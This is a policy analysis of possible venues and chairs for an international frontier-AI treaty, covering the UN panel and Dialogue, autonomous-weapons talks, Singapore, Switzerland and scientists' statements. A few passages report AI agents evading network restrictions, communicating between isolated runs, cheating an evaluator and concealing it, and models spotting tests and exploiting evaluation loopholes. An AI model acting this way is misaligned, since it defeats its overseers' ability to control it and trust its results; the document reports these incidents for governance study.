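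The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets for up to two days a year, alternately in Geneva and New York. The resolution calls it "a platform to discuss international cooperation", and it is open to companies, scientists and campaigners as well as governments. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a non-binding summary of each meeting. The resolution doesn't mention a treaty or negotiations. Its closest provision instructs the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, due in May 2027, to consult governments and "agree on common understandings on priority areas". The results will feed into a review of the Compact in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when governments may also decide whether to continue the two bodies. This process will not lead to treaty talks before late 2027, though the Assembly could start them sooner by passing a separate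 resolution.

The resolution also excludes military AI, and the exclusion grew broader during drafting. A June 2025 version of the UN's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) mentioned the "non-military domain" only in describing the Compact. The next draft added that the resolution "does not touch" AI for military purposes. The final text applies the exclusion to all the work of the panel and the Dialogue. This would be a problem for a frontier-AI agreement, because a model that can find flaws in a company's network can also find them in an enemy's. Guterres said at the first Dialogue that AI crosses the line between civilian and military use.

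Money is also short. The Secretary-General must support both bodies "within existing resources", and the resolution invites voluntary contributions from governments, foundations and private companies, provided that the contributions are publicly disclosed. Disclosure helps, but a panel that took money from AI developers would be somewhat less useful to treaty negotiators.

### The vote on the panel

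Guterres's office chose the 40 names from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. No government had asked for a vote on the resolution in August 2025, but the United States asked for one when the names came before the Assembly on 12 February 2026. The UN's meeting record, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, lists 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote.

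The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee because he helped run a large state-owned bank. The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence* notes that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, alongside Russia and China.

They wanted different things from the panel. The British delegate asked its members to publish their rules for using evidence and settling disagreements. The Chinese delegate wanted the panel to treat help for developing countries as a "core issue". Still, few proposals on AI have brought Britain, China and Russia together against the United States. The result is good evidence that most governments accept the UN as a source of information on AI, but weaker evidence that they would accept its rules.

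### What the two bodies have produced

The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its appointment. According to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), the panel put the American share of computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at 75% and the Chinese share at 15%. It also warned that many countries cannot evaluate the most advanced systems themselves. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who chairs the panel with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said the report included only findings with broad scientific agreement.

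The first Dialogue followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, chaired by El Salvador and Estonia. Nearly 4,000 people registered or attended. In the opening session, transcribed in the UN's *Setting the Scene*, the Estonian co-chair said the aim was "not to eliminate differences, but to better understand them". He also hoped for a "San Francisco moment", a reference to the conference that wrote the UN Charter in 1945. Guterres asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. He proposed a pledge on child safety and said that more than 20 governments had nominated centres for a network to train officials and researchers. These projects are worthwhile, but the Dialogue had 1,600 written contributions and no draft, whereas the San Francisco conference worked from a draft that four powers had prepared the year before.

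The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September, about two months after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The brief summarises how, between May and July, the agents got around network restrictions, communicated between test runs that were supposed to be separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No person directed the individual steps.

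In the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel defines loss of control as people's inability to dependably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. Bengio said in the release that three conditions had come together: a goal that conflicts with what people intended, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. The panel thought careless security was the most obvious lesson, but it was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do.

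A treaty drafter would find the brief's definition useful, because 40 scientists from 37 countries produced it and it describes a condition that an investigator could look for. The brief's observation that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern would also be useful, as a strong argument for an international reporting duty. The brief gives no probability for a severe loss of control and makes no recommendations, as the mandate requires. It lists practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options.

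The panel depends on what others disclose. Its evidence came from the two companies, published research and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Guterres urged frontier laboratories and safety institutes to engage with the panel (WAM, 2026), but none of them has to.

The panel can work fast partly because governments do not edit its findings. According to its press release, UN officials neither review nor approve them, whereas governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line before publication. That process slows the IPCC badly but makes it hard for governments to disown the text, while a government that dislikes one of the AI panel's findings can say it never agreed to it.

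### The Security Council, 23 September 2026

Two days after the brief, France held a high-level meeting on AI as that month's president of the Security Council. Britain had organised the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The 2026 meeting drew more attention because the speakers were Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face.

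Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). He also called for licensing of frontier AI (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the most practical suggestion for a drafter, which was to start with "narrow" agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons (dpa-AFX, *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns*, 2026).

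Governments disagreed much more than the experts did. France's foreign minister urged states to write rules together within the UN. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Russia's delegate wanted each state to decide its own controls, and any dialogue to be limited to governments and based on consensus. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", while China's ambassador, Fu Cong, attacked "certain major Powers" for seeking "digital hegemony" (both quoted in dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*). Britain's foreign secretary wanted rules and agreed with the companies' warnings, but he proposed using his country's G20 presidency, rather than the UN, to agree standards (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC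 on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

The Security Council is the only candidate with the legal power to bind every UN member without a treaty. In 2004 its resolution 1540 obliged all states to pass laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of non-state groups. A similar resolution on AI and biological weapons is conceivable, and it would fit Amodei's narrow approach. But the United States, China and Russia could each veto it, and it would set rules for how the American and Chinese governments regulate their own leading companies, whereas the 2004 resolution required comparatively little of the powers that wrote it.

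### How the consensus rule works in practice

The UN's longest-running attempt to write rules on AI concerns autonomous weapons. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Each of its protocols covers a type of weapon, such as mines or blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

In 2023 the parties gave a group of governmental experts three years to write down what a future agreement might contain. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*, the group was to formulate "by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument—without prejudging its nature". The last phrase let governments that opposed a treaty take part alongside those that wanted one, because they could treat the text as a discussion paper rather than a first draft.

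The group made more progress than its reputation suggests. Its Dutch chair circulated a draft in December 2025. During one week of talks in March 2026, the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of that text rose from over 40 to over 70, helped by a group of African states, according to WILPF (2026), a women's peace organisation. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaigners, counted 66 parties to the convention among them, just over half of the convention's parties. The chair later told governments that the experts had adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September (UN transcript, 2026). The United States and Russia, both parties to the convention, could have blocked the report but did not.

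The parties took the question of what to do with the text to the conference they hold in Geneva every five years. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) formally proposed opening negotiations. Nearly 100 states wanted binding rules, according to The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

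The seven countries would probably have won under a majority rule, but the consensus rule let the other side hold out. Russia's procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings early in the week, which left less time for substantive talks. After four in the morning on 21 November, the parties reached a compromise to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. The same group of experts will develop it and recommend whether it should be legally binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

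The compromise text uses "elaborate" instead of "negotiate", and "instrument" instead of "protocol", which would have been binding. The dispute over procedure also meant that the conference never reviewed how well parties comply with the existing convention. In an Associated Press story carried by WFTV (2026), Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "diplomats are very slow". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding agreement remained open. She has a point, because the earlier mandate covered only "elements" and the new one covers a whole text. But in two years the recommendation on the text's legal status will face the same consensus rule, and the same three governments can object again.

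Campaigners blame the consensus rule for nearly all of this, and Human Rights Watch accused some states of "weaponizing" it. But the rule also keeps the leading military powers in the talks. It led to a text in September that 128 states accepted, though it fails when states have to take on a duty.

Governments should find more common ground on frontier AI than on autonomous weapons, because armies want autonomous weapons while no government wants an AI system it cannot stop. But a frontier-AI treaty would restrict the most valuable companies in the world, and its definitions would be harder to write. A consensus rule would also give a veto to states with no leading developers. Russia could hold up an agreement between the United States and China for reasons unrelated to AI.

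### A mandate by vote

States can avoid the consensus rule by going through the General Assembly, which decides by majority, or by two thirds on important questions. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in its disarmament committee calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross, as quoted by A News. That is 35 more states than are party to the weapons convention.

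Other treaties have gone this way, with different results:

- The Arms Trade Treaty failed under consensus in March 2013, when Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it. Its supporters took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it days later by 154 votes to 3. China joined in 2020. The United States signed but never ratified.
- The Assembly voted in 2016 to start talks on banning nuclear weapons, and 122 states adopted the treaty in 2017. No nuclear-armed state took part or has joined since.
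- In 2019 the Assembly approved talks on a cybercrime convention, a Russian initiative, by only 79 votes to 60. The United States voted against and then negotiated anyway. The committee's rules allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed, and in December 2024 the Assembly adopted the convention without a vote.

The cybercrime talks are the most encouraging precedent for supporters of a UN treaty on frontier AI. The United States stayed in because other governments would have written the rules on electronic evidence and police cooperation without it, and those rules would still have affected American companies. The possibility of a vote also discouraged delegations from blocking agreement just to be obstructive.

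This would probably not work for AI at present. The panel received 117 votes, so the Assembly could probably pass a mandate over American objections. But if the United States stayed away, the treaty would not cover the country that, by the panel's count, has three quarters of the computing power, and it would resemble the ban on nuclear weapons more than the cybercrime convention. China's position is less clear than its speeches suggest. Fu told the Council on 25 November that the UN should be the main channel for governing technology, according to the Egyptian site El Balad, but that does not commit Beijing to accept a majority decision on its own companies. China abstained on the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, which Nabil's *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* cites to show how far apart governments are even on non-binding texts.

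### Who would run the secretariat

The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which reports to the Secretary-General and is headed by his envoy Amandeep Gill, already coordinates support for the scientific panel. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO do the same for the Dialogue.

The ITU, based in Geneva, sets technical standards for telecommunications. The United States and China are both members, and an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, has led it since 2023. Nabil, who opposes creating a new AI agency, would give the ITU a larger role in AI standards. This makes sense for formats and vocabulary, such as a common form for incident reports. But the ITU has no record of testing frontier models, and its standards are voluntary unless a government writes them into law. Companies also take part in its working groups, which would be awkward in talks about restraining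 them.

UNESCO has more of a record on AI itself. In 2021 its members adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI, one of the first texts on the subject with worldwide support. But the recommendation is not binding, and the United States, one of the two major AI powers, is leaving UNESCO at the end of December 2026. Its departure would make UNESCO a poor choice of secretariat for a treaty that needs the US signature.

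The Secretary-General's departments are better suited. The UN Secretariat serves the weapons talks and many other negotiations, and the Secretary-General is the depositary of more than 500 multilateral treaties. The Secretariat's lawyers know how to write the clauses on signature, entry into force and amendment. Gill's office knows the subject but is small, and its authority depends largely on how much attention the Secretary-General gives it.

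A new Secretary-General takes office on 1 January 2027. Guterres made AI one of his main causes. He gave governments until the end of 2026 to conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons, and in September he supported the idea of a new international institution for frontier AI, which Norway, Finland and others had proposed. Governments missed the treaty deadline, and his successor need not pursue the new institution. A Secretary-General can propose, appoint envoys and set deadlines, but cannot make states negotiate.

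The General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Security Council's recommendation, and any permanent member can veto a candidate. The next Secretary-General will therefore be someone neither Washington nor Beijing vetoed, which is stronger evidence of neutrality than any single government can offer. But the process also favours people who have avoided quarrels with either power, and pressing for controls on frontier AI would start a quarrel with the Trump administration.

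### What the UN could draft

The UN has the broadest legitimacy of any candidate and is the only one in which every government already has a seat. Its technical capacity is modest because its scientific panel can interpret other people's tests but runs none. It is neutral in its membership and staffing. American and Chinese officials both attend its meetings, though American officials said in 2026 that the UN should stay out of AI regulation.

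The UN could host a treaty conference and run its secretariat, as it did for the IAEA Statute in 1956, but a much smaller group should draft the text. The scientific panel could supply definitions of "loss of control" and "reportable incident" for the technical annex, then explain them to the many governments that have no testers of their own. The General Assembly could convene the talks, but it should wait until the United States and China have at least begun on a text, and the rules should allow a two-thirds vote if consensus fails.

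## Singapore and Switzerland since 2025: neutral chairs and hosts

Neither Washington nor Beijing would accept a chair from the other at a treaty conference on AI. Governments usually solve this problem by choosing a diplomat from a small country. Singaporean and Swiss diplomats have chaired several difficult negotiations. On AI, Singapore brings together scientists from rival countries to agree on research priorities, and Switzerland will host the next global AI summit.

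People call both countries neutral, but for different reasons. Singapore has close ties to both major AI powers. China is its largest trading partner in goods, while the United States is its largest foreign investor and sends warships to Singapore's naval base. Diplomats whom both sides trust can carry proposals between delegations and suggest compromise wording. Switzerland is a good host because it belongs to no military alliance and rivals can meet there without either travelling to the other's country. Mediating is harder than hosting, because a mediator must keep both sides' trust even when talks are going badly, while a host only needs them to attend.

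### The Singapore Consensus

On 26 April 2025, while many AI researchers were in Singapore for a large academic conference, the government gathered more than 100 people from 11 countries to discuss AI safety. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Participants from China came from Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

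*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) began as a consultation draft written by a committee of eight, including three members from American universities and two from Tsinghua. Participants then commented on the draft over several rounds. Chinese scientists therefore worked on the text from the beginning, which the network of AI safety institutes has never allowed them to do.

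The text sorts technical research into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. It leaves out policy research, including who should regulate AI and how. The most useful part for a treaty drafter is a list of "areas of mutual interest", meaning safety work that rivals would gain from sharing, much as Boeing and Airbus share safety information. The list starts with carefully defined risk thresholds and includes some methods of verification, two of the hardest things an AI treaty would have to settle. But the scientists agreed only that these were worth studying jointly, and they proposed no threshold.

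Singapore held a second meeting in May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) lists contributors from 13 countries. Chinese companies took part this time, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, as did a research academy under China's industry ministry. Five of the 14 steering committee members worked at Chinese institutions. The new edition adds a fourth area, preparing society for failures and misuse, and recommends that researchers define workable "red lines" for loss of control.

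Its companion report on AI agents may be more useful for drafting. It sets out ten principles, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it, and describes the existing rules on each in jurisdictions including the United States, China, Singapore and the EU. The safety institutes' guidance of July 2026 left out agents, so drafters of a technical annex could start from this comparison.

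Neither edition commits a government to anything. Contributors to the first spoke only for themselves, and Bengio and colleagues call the second "not a policy document". British, Japanese and Korean safety institutes are listed as contributors to both editions, but no US federal agency is listed in either. Singapore has shown that it can get American and Chinese laboratories to agree on what to research. Getting the two governments to agree on prohibitions is harder, and would be hard to do without that agreement on research.

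Singapore also has its own AI safety institute, which has been a research centre at Nanyang Technological University since May 2024 and led two of the joint testing exercises described earlier. No Singaporean company builds frontier models. The national AI programme adapts foreign models, including Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, to Southeast Asian languages.

### Two Singaporean chairs

Rena Lee, Singapore's ambassador for oceans, presided over the UN conference that wrote a treaty on biodiversity in the high seas, the waters beyond any country's jurisdiction. She began in 2018 by circulating papers that listed the options governments had raised, and wrote a full draft treaty in 2019, after delegations asked for one. She revised it between rounds and left disputed passages in square brackets, while facilitators from other delegations worked on separate parts. The pandemic delayed the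 fourth session by two years, and the fifth, in August 2022, ended without agreement.

The delegations finished on 4 March 2023 after negotiating through the night. Lee then refused to reopen the substance, leaving only legal editing and translation before the conference adopted the treaty in June. It did so without a vote, although Russia distanced itself from the decision. The General Assembly had allowed the conference to decide by a two-thirds majority if consensus failed, and delegations knew this throughout. The treaty came into force in January 2026. China has ratified it, but the United States had only signed it by then.

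Burhan Gafoor, Singapore's ambassador to the UN in New York, chaired a UN working group on cybersecurity from 2021 to 2025. The group was open to every member state and decided by consensus. Agreement was difficult because Russia wanted to move towards a binding treaty, while the United States and its allies preferred existing law and voluntary norms. Russia also launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine between the group's first and second sessions.

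Gafoor drafted a progress report each year, and all the governments adopted these reports in July 2022, 2023 and 2024. Each one gave the next round some wording that governments could not easily disown. The 2024 report included an annex on the shape of the group's permanent successor, which had been the main dispute. In 2025 he drafted and revised the final report, removing proposals that one side or another rejected, including one for a subgroup on norms and international law. The working group adopted it by consensus on 11 July 2025, with the United States, China and Russia all taking part. The report sets up a permanent UN forum on cybersecurity and creates no binding duties.

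In both negotiations the chair also drafted the text, and governments accepted this because neither Singaporean was defending a national draft. Lee's treaty is better evidence that a Singaporean can produce binding law, while Gafoor's report is better evidence about the politics of AI, since it dealt with security and the same three powers had to agree. The most he could get from them was a forum for further talks. A frontier-AI treaty would require a binding text agreed by governments as divided as those Gafoor dealt with, which no Singaporean chair has yet produced.

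Tommy Koh of Singapore presided over the last stage of the UN conference on the law of the sea, which adopted its convention in 1982. The Reagan administration objected to the rules on seabed mining and voted against the convention, and the United States has still not joined it. A good chair can find wording that brings in a hesitant government, but Koh did not change the mind of one that objected to the substance.

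### Pressure on Singapore

AI chips have made Singapore's position between the United States and China more uncomfortable. In Nvidia's financial year to January 2025, customers billed in Singapore accounted for about 18% of revenue, although less than 2% of sales were shipped there. Many companies pay through Singapore offices, but American officials wanted to know whether the Chinese developer DeepSeek had obtained restricted chips through the country. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about the final users of servers that probably contained Nvidia chips.

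The charges rested on Singapore's own criminal law. The government says it has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, but will not let companies use Singapore to evade them by deception. This position lets it cooperate with Washington without adopting American policy, and is probably about as balanced as a government can manage here. It would still be awkward in treaty talks. If an agreement tracked advanced chips for verification, inspectors would want to visit Singapore's trading companies, among others, and a Singaporean chair would have a national stake in that clause.

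Singapore also joined the American-led Pax Silica group in December 2025. But the Biden administration's chip rule of January 2025 had left Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates out of the 18 close partners with nearly unrestricted access. The Trump administration cancelled the rule in May 2025. China has continued to send companies and scientists to Singapore's meetings, so there is no sign yet that Beijing regards Singapore as part of an American bloc.

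Singapore's own proposals may be a larger problem than chips. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong was among the first signatories to the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which calls for mandatory testing before release and for UN members to explore an international institution that could enable verification. Neither major power signed. Foreign Minister Balakrishnan proposed a framework convention the same month. Lee and Gafoor chaired talks that other states had wanted and the General Assembly had authorised. A Singaporean chairing talks on Singapore's own idea would find it harder to persuade the Trump administration that the chair had no position.

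### Geneva in June 2027

Switzerland will host the fifth global AI summit at the Palexpo centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the federal communications office BAKOM, gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and the two priorities as AI as a source of prosperity and its safe and responsible use. The government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to shape the programme and bring in participants. The guest list includes governments, international organisations, companies, universities and civil society. The summit runs back-to-back with AI for Good, the International Telecommunication Union's yearly fair, so many guests will already be in the city.

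Switzerland planned a modest summit in Geneva. Internal government papers in UVEK's *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026) show that in June 2025 the ministries for communications and foreign affairs recommended inviting ministers instead of heads of state or government, mainly because of security costs. They budgeted about 5 million francs, compared with about 43 million for the Bletchley summit. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the cost of the main event at around 6 million francs and promises that sponsors will have no influence on the agenda or the political results.

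According to the papers, the ministries wanted Switzerland to be a "bridge-builder" while great powers divided the world into spheres of influence. They also wanted to protect Geneva, because the UN's headquarters was trying to move digital policy to New York and Gulf states were courting international organisations. In September 2026 Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, told a business forum that the most important goal was to show Switzerland as the best place to invest in AI projects, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). These motives are not unusual for a summit host, but they suggest that the organisers will not want a fight over treaty limits to spoil the event.

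ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) draws on a preparatory consultation, which comprised a roundtable and 52 written submissions from government, business, universities and NGOs. It recommends practical tools, such as audit templates and sandboxes for trying out new systems, and advises against turning the summit into "a universal treaty process". The consultation took place in the spring, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. BAKOM describes the summit's framework as open enough to take in new developments, and NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) reports that Rösti wants "stable and effective processes" for international dialogue. That leaves room for expert talks on a technical annex alongside the main programme, like the nuclear experts' meeting of 1955.

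### Swiss chairs and Swiss neutrality

Switzerland has provided chairs for negotiations as well as venues. Thomas Schneider, who chaired the negotiations on the Council of Europe's AI convention, is now helping to prepare the summit as vice-director of the communications office. China and Russia were absent from those negotiations, but both attended the November 2026 weapons conference, which Julien Thöni chaired. The News reported that he called the two-year mandate it produced a "concrete result". That is fair, though the consensus rule left him little room to achieve more.

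American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for their first governmental talks devoted to AI, which Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed to hold the previous November. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, and Yang Tao of the foreign ministry led the Chinese. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on technology. The two governments published separate accounts and no joint text. Switzerland provided neutral ground but, as far as the public record shows, took no part in the discussion.

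Beijing seems comfortable with Switzerland. The two countries have had a free trade agreement since 2014, and Switzerland has not adopted the EU's sanctions on Chinese officials over Xinjiang. In May 2025 Chinese and American negotiators agreed a tariff truce in Geneva. But Switzerland is vulnerable to American pressure. In August 2025 the United States put a 39% tariff on Swiss goods, and cut it to 15% in November after the Swiss promised large investments. Under that sort of pressure, the Swiss government might hesitate to back a chair whose compromise the White House disliked.

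Russia's view of Switzerland is much worse. After Switzerland adopted the EU's sanctions over the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Russia put it on a list of "unfriendly" states. Russia then refused to let the Swiss represent Ukrainian interests in Moscow, saying they were no longer neutral. The Swiss did not invite Russia to the Ukraine peace summit they hosted in June 2024. Swiss officials said that China and Brazil would not take part unless both Russia and Ukraine attended, DT Next reported. China objected to the guest list, which is little evidence of its opinion of Switzerland, but does show that Russia's absence can keep China away too.

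But the list of unfriendly states does not reliably predict whom Russia will work with. Singapore is also on it, because it imposed its own sanctions, yet Russia accepted Gafoor's report. Russia also attended the conference that Thöni chaired. It seems to distinguish between a meeting run by the Swiss government and a UN meeting with a Swiss chair. If an AI treaty were to include Russia, this would be a reason to hold the conference in Geneva under UN rules rather than as a Swiss initiative.

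Swiss officials chose the name "Geneva AI Summit" partly to express neutrality, according to ThePrint's *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights* (2026). Switzerland's other commitments make neutrality harder. At the UN's first Global Dialogue in July, Rösti spoke for about 40 countries in the Freedom Online Coalition, which promotes human rights online and which Switzerland chairs this year, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). China was never a member, and Trump ordered the United States out in January 2026. Lombardini, in *Genf als Bühne*, writes that Switzerland also wants to present its own approach of regulating AI sector by sector. Washington may well like that approach, but promoting it makes Switzerland a less neutral host.

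The United States and China may not need a neutral host. After Geneva, their trade negotiators moved on to London, Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur. In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi discussed AI directly, and Putin joined them for a three-way meeting. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi both favoured safeguards "at least on a minimal basis", according to iDNES.cz's Czech report *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Asked what that meant, he said they had not discussed definitions. The two leaders lacked someone to turn a vague agreement into wording, which is closer to what Singapore offers.

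### The Gulf states and South Korea

The United Arab Emirates will host the summit after Geneva's, in 2028, as Swissinfo notes. It has more money than Switzerland and far better relations with Moscow. It also has a record as a chair. At the 2023 climate conference in Dubai, Sultan Al Jaber, who also ran the national oil company, got nearly 200 governments, including the United States and China, to agree on moving away from fossil fuels. On AI, though, the Emirates depend on American permission to import chips for some of the world's largest planned data centres, and they joined Pax Silica in January 2026. The foreign ministers of the Emirates and Bahrain both signed the Call for Control. Saudi Arabia hosted American and Russian negotiators in Riyadh in 2025, so the Gulf can compete with Geneva as a meeting place, but it has fewer people who have written technical treaties.

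South Korea has already hosted an AI summit, and it did not sign the Call for Control in September. It also has a testing institute and companies that make essential AI components. Its weakness is its treaty alliance with the United States, which has about 28,500 troops on Korean territory. At a meeting on military AI in Seoul in September 2024, around 60 countries endorsed a set of principles, but China declined. Korea did better as chair of APEC, the forum of Pacific economies. In autumn 2025 all 21 members, including the United States and China, endorsed an AI initiative that dealt mostly with growth and cooperation. Like Britain at Bletchley, Korea can get both powers to sign a text if it commits them to little.

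### What small states could draft

Singapore has useful technical capacity for its size, with testers who have led joint exercises and a document that American and Chinese laboratories helped write. Switzerland has strong universities but no institute in the testing network. Neither country has a mandate to start treaty talks, and neither could make the United States and China attend. Singapore has better access to both governments' experts, while Switzerland has shown that both governments will come to Geneva. Neither is perfectly neutral. Singapore is affected by American chip controls and is advocating its own convention, and Russia no longer accepts the Swiss government as impartial.

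A Singaporean would be a strong choice to chair the negotiations and lead the drafting of the main text, once the United States and China had agreed on the basic terms. Singapore would do best to let other governments sponsor its framework convention first. Geneva would suit the conference and meetings of technical experts, preferably under UN rules. Singapore's communications regulator, which supplied four of the seven secretariat staff for the 2026 consensus, could also supply staff for a group working on the annex.

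Small states cannot set the limits themselves. They have no frontier developers to restrain, so they have nothing to offer in exchange for American or Chinese restraint, and they would need data from the two powers to choose a threshold.

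## Scientists and civil society since 2023: treaty texts written outside government

Whoever chairs treaty talks will need a text to start from. As far as the public record shows, no government has published a draft treaty on frontier AI, but researchers at an American non-profit published a complete one in 2025. Chinese and Western scientists have also signed five joint statements since 2023.

### The scientists' dialogues

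The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) began in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, both Turing Award winners, convened the first meeting with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) lists the organisers as the research non-profit FAR.AI, Russell's centre at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private conferences.

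The first statement was largely about funding. Its signatories asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit work in at least the same proportion (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*). In Beijing in March 2024, a group that now included Geoffrey Hinton called for "red lines" that would bar any developer from building systems that could replicate or improve themselves on their own, seek power or deceive their makers.

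The third statement, signed in Venice in September 2024, comes closest to a treaty outline. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* summarizes it. Developers would have to show their own national authorities that a system will not cross the red lines. An international body would coordinate the rules, and states could enforce them on one another, for example by making market access depend on compliance. The scientists called this body an initial mechanism and expected states to go further later.

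The scientists met in Shanghai in July 2025 to discuss AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, and in London in April 2026 to discuss a narrower subject. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) summarises their warning that people with little technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They asked states to recognise the spread of such attacks and of biological misuse as a common threat. They asked less of governments than they had in Venice, and this request is probably nearer to what Washington and Beijing could sign, since neither wants criminals to have these tools.

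The dialogues have influenced the membership of official bodies more clearly than official wording. All four founders hold roles in the International AI Safety Report, Bengio as chair and the others as senior advisers, and all four sit on the steering committee of the 2026 Singapore Consensus. The institution suggested in the Call for Control could also set standards and, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports, convene governments when AI systems cross capability thresholds. This resembles the Venice outline, though there is no public evidence that the leaders drew on it.

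The evidence that scientists influenced the Chinese government is weaker. The Shanghai meeting ended on 25 July 2025. The next day, Premier Li Qiang called for a global governance framework "as soon as possible", as quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The timing suggests a link, but Li's government must have prepared its plan well before the scientists signed anything.

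### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at Bletchley asked for a shared scientific account of advanced AI, and the first full edition came out in January 2025. The second, written by more than 30 people (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), followed in February 2026. Advisers nominated by governments could comment on technical points, but the writers had full discretion over the content. Britain's AI Security Institute supplied nine of the 14 secretariat staff, and Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal, supplied the other five.

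The new edition covers only risks that arise at the frontier. Its most useful finding for a treaty drafter is that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. The edition also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may lock in poor rules by acting early or leave people exposed by waiting for proof.

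The report leaves policy choices to governments, and none of them has to defend the result as its own position. Its rule against policy advice helped persuade governments to take part, but it also limits the report's use to a treaty drafter, because the report contains no threshold or draft clause. The rule did not keep the support of the United States, which backed the first edition but declined to back the second, whose list of nominating countries includes China. The United States also voted against the members of the UN scientific panel, even though that panel has a similar rule.

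### A complete draft from MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, has warned for more than two decades about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In November 2025 four of its researchers published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains draft articles with a commentary on each. They think that superintelligence could cause human extinction and that nobody knows how to make it safe. Their agreement would therefore halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing AI.

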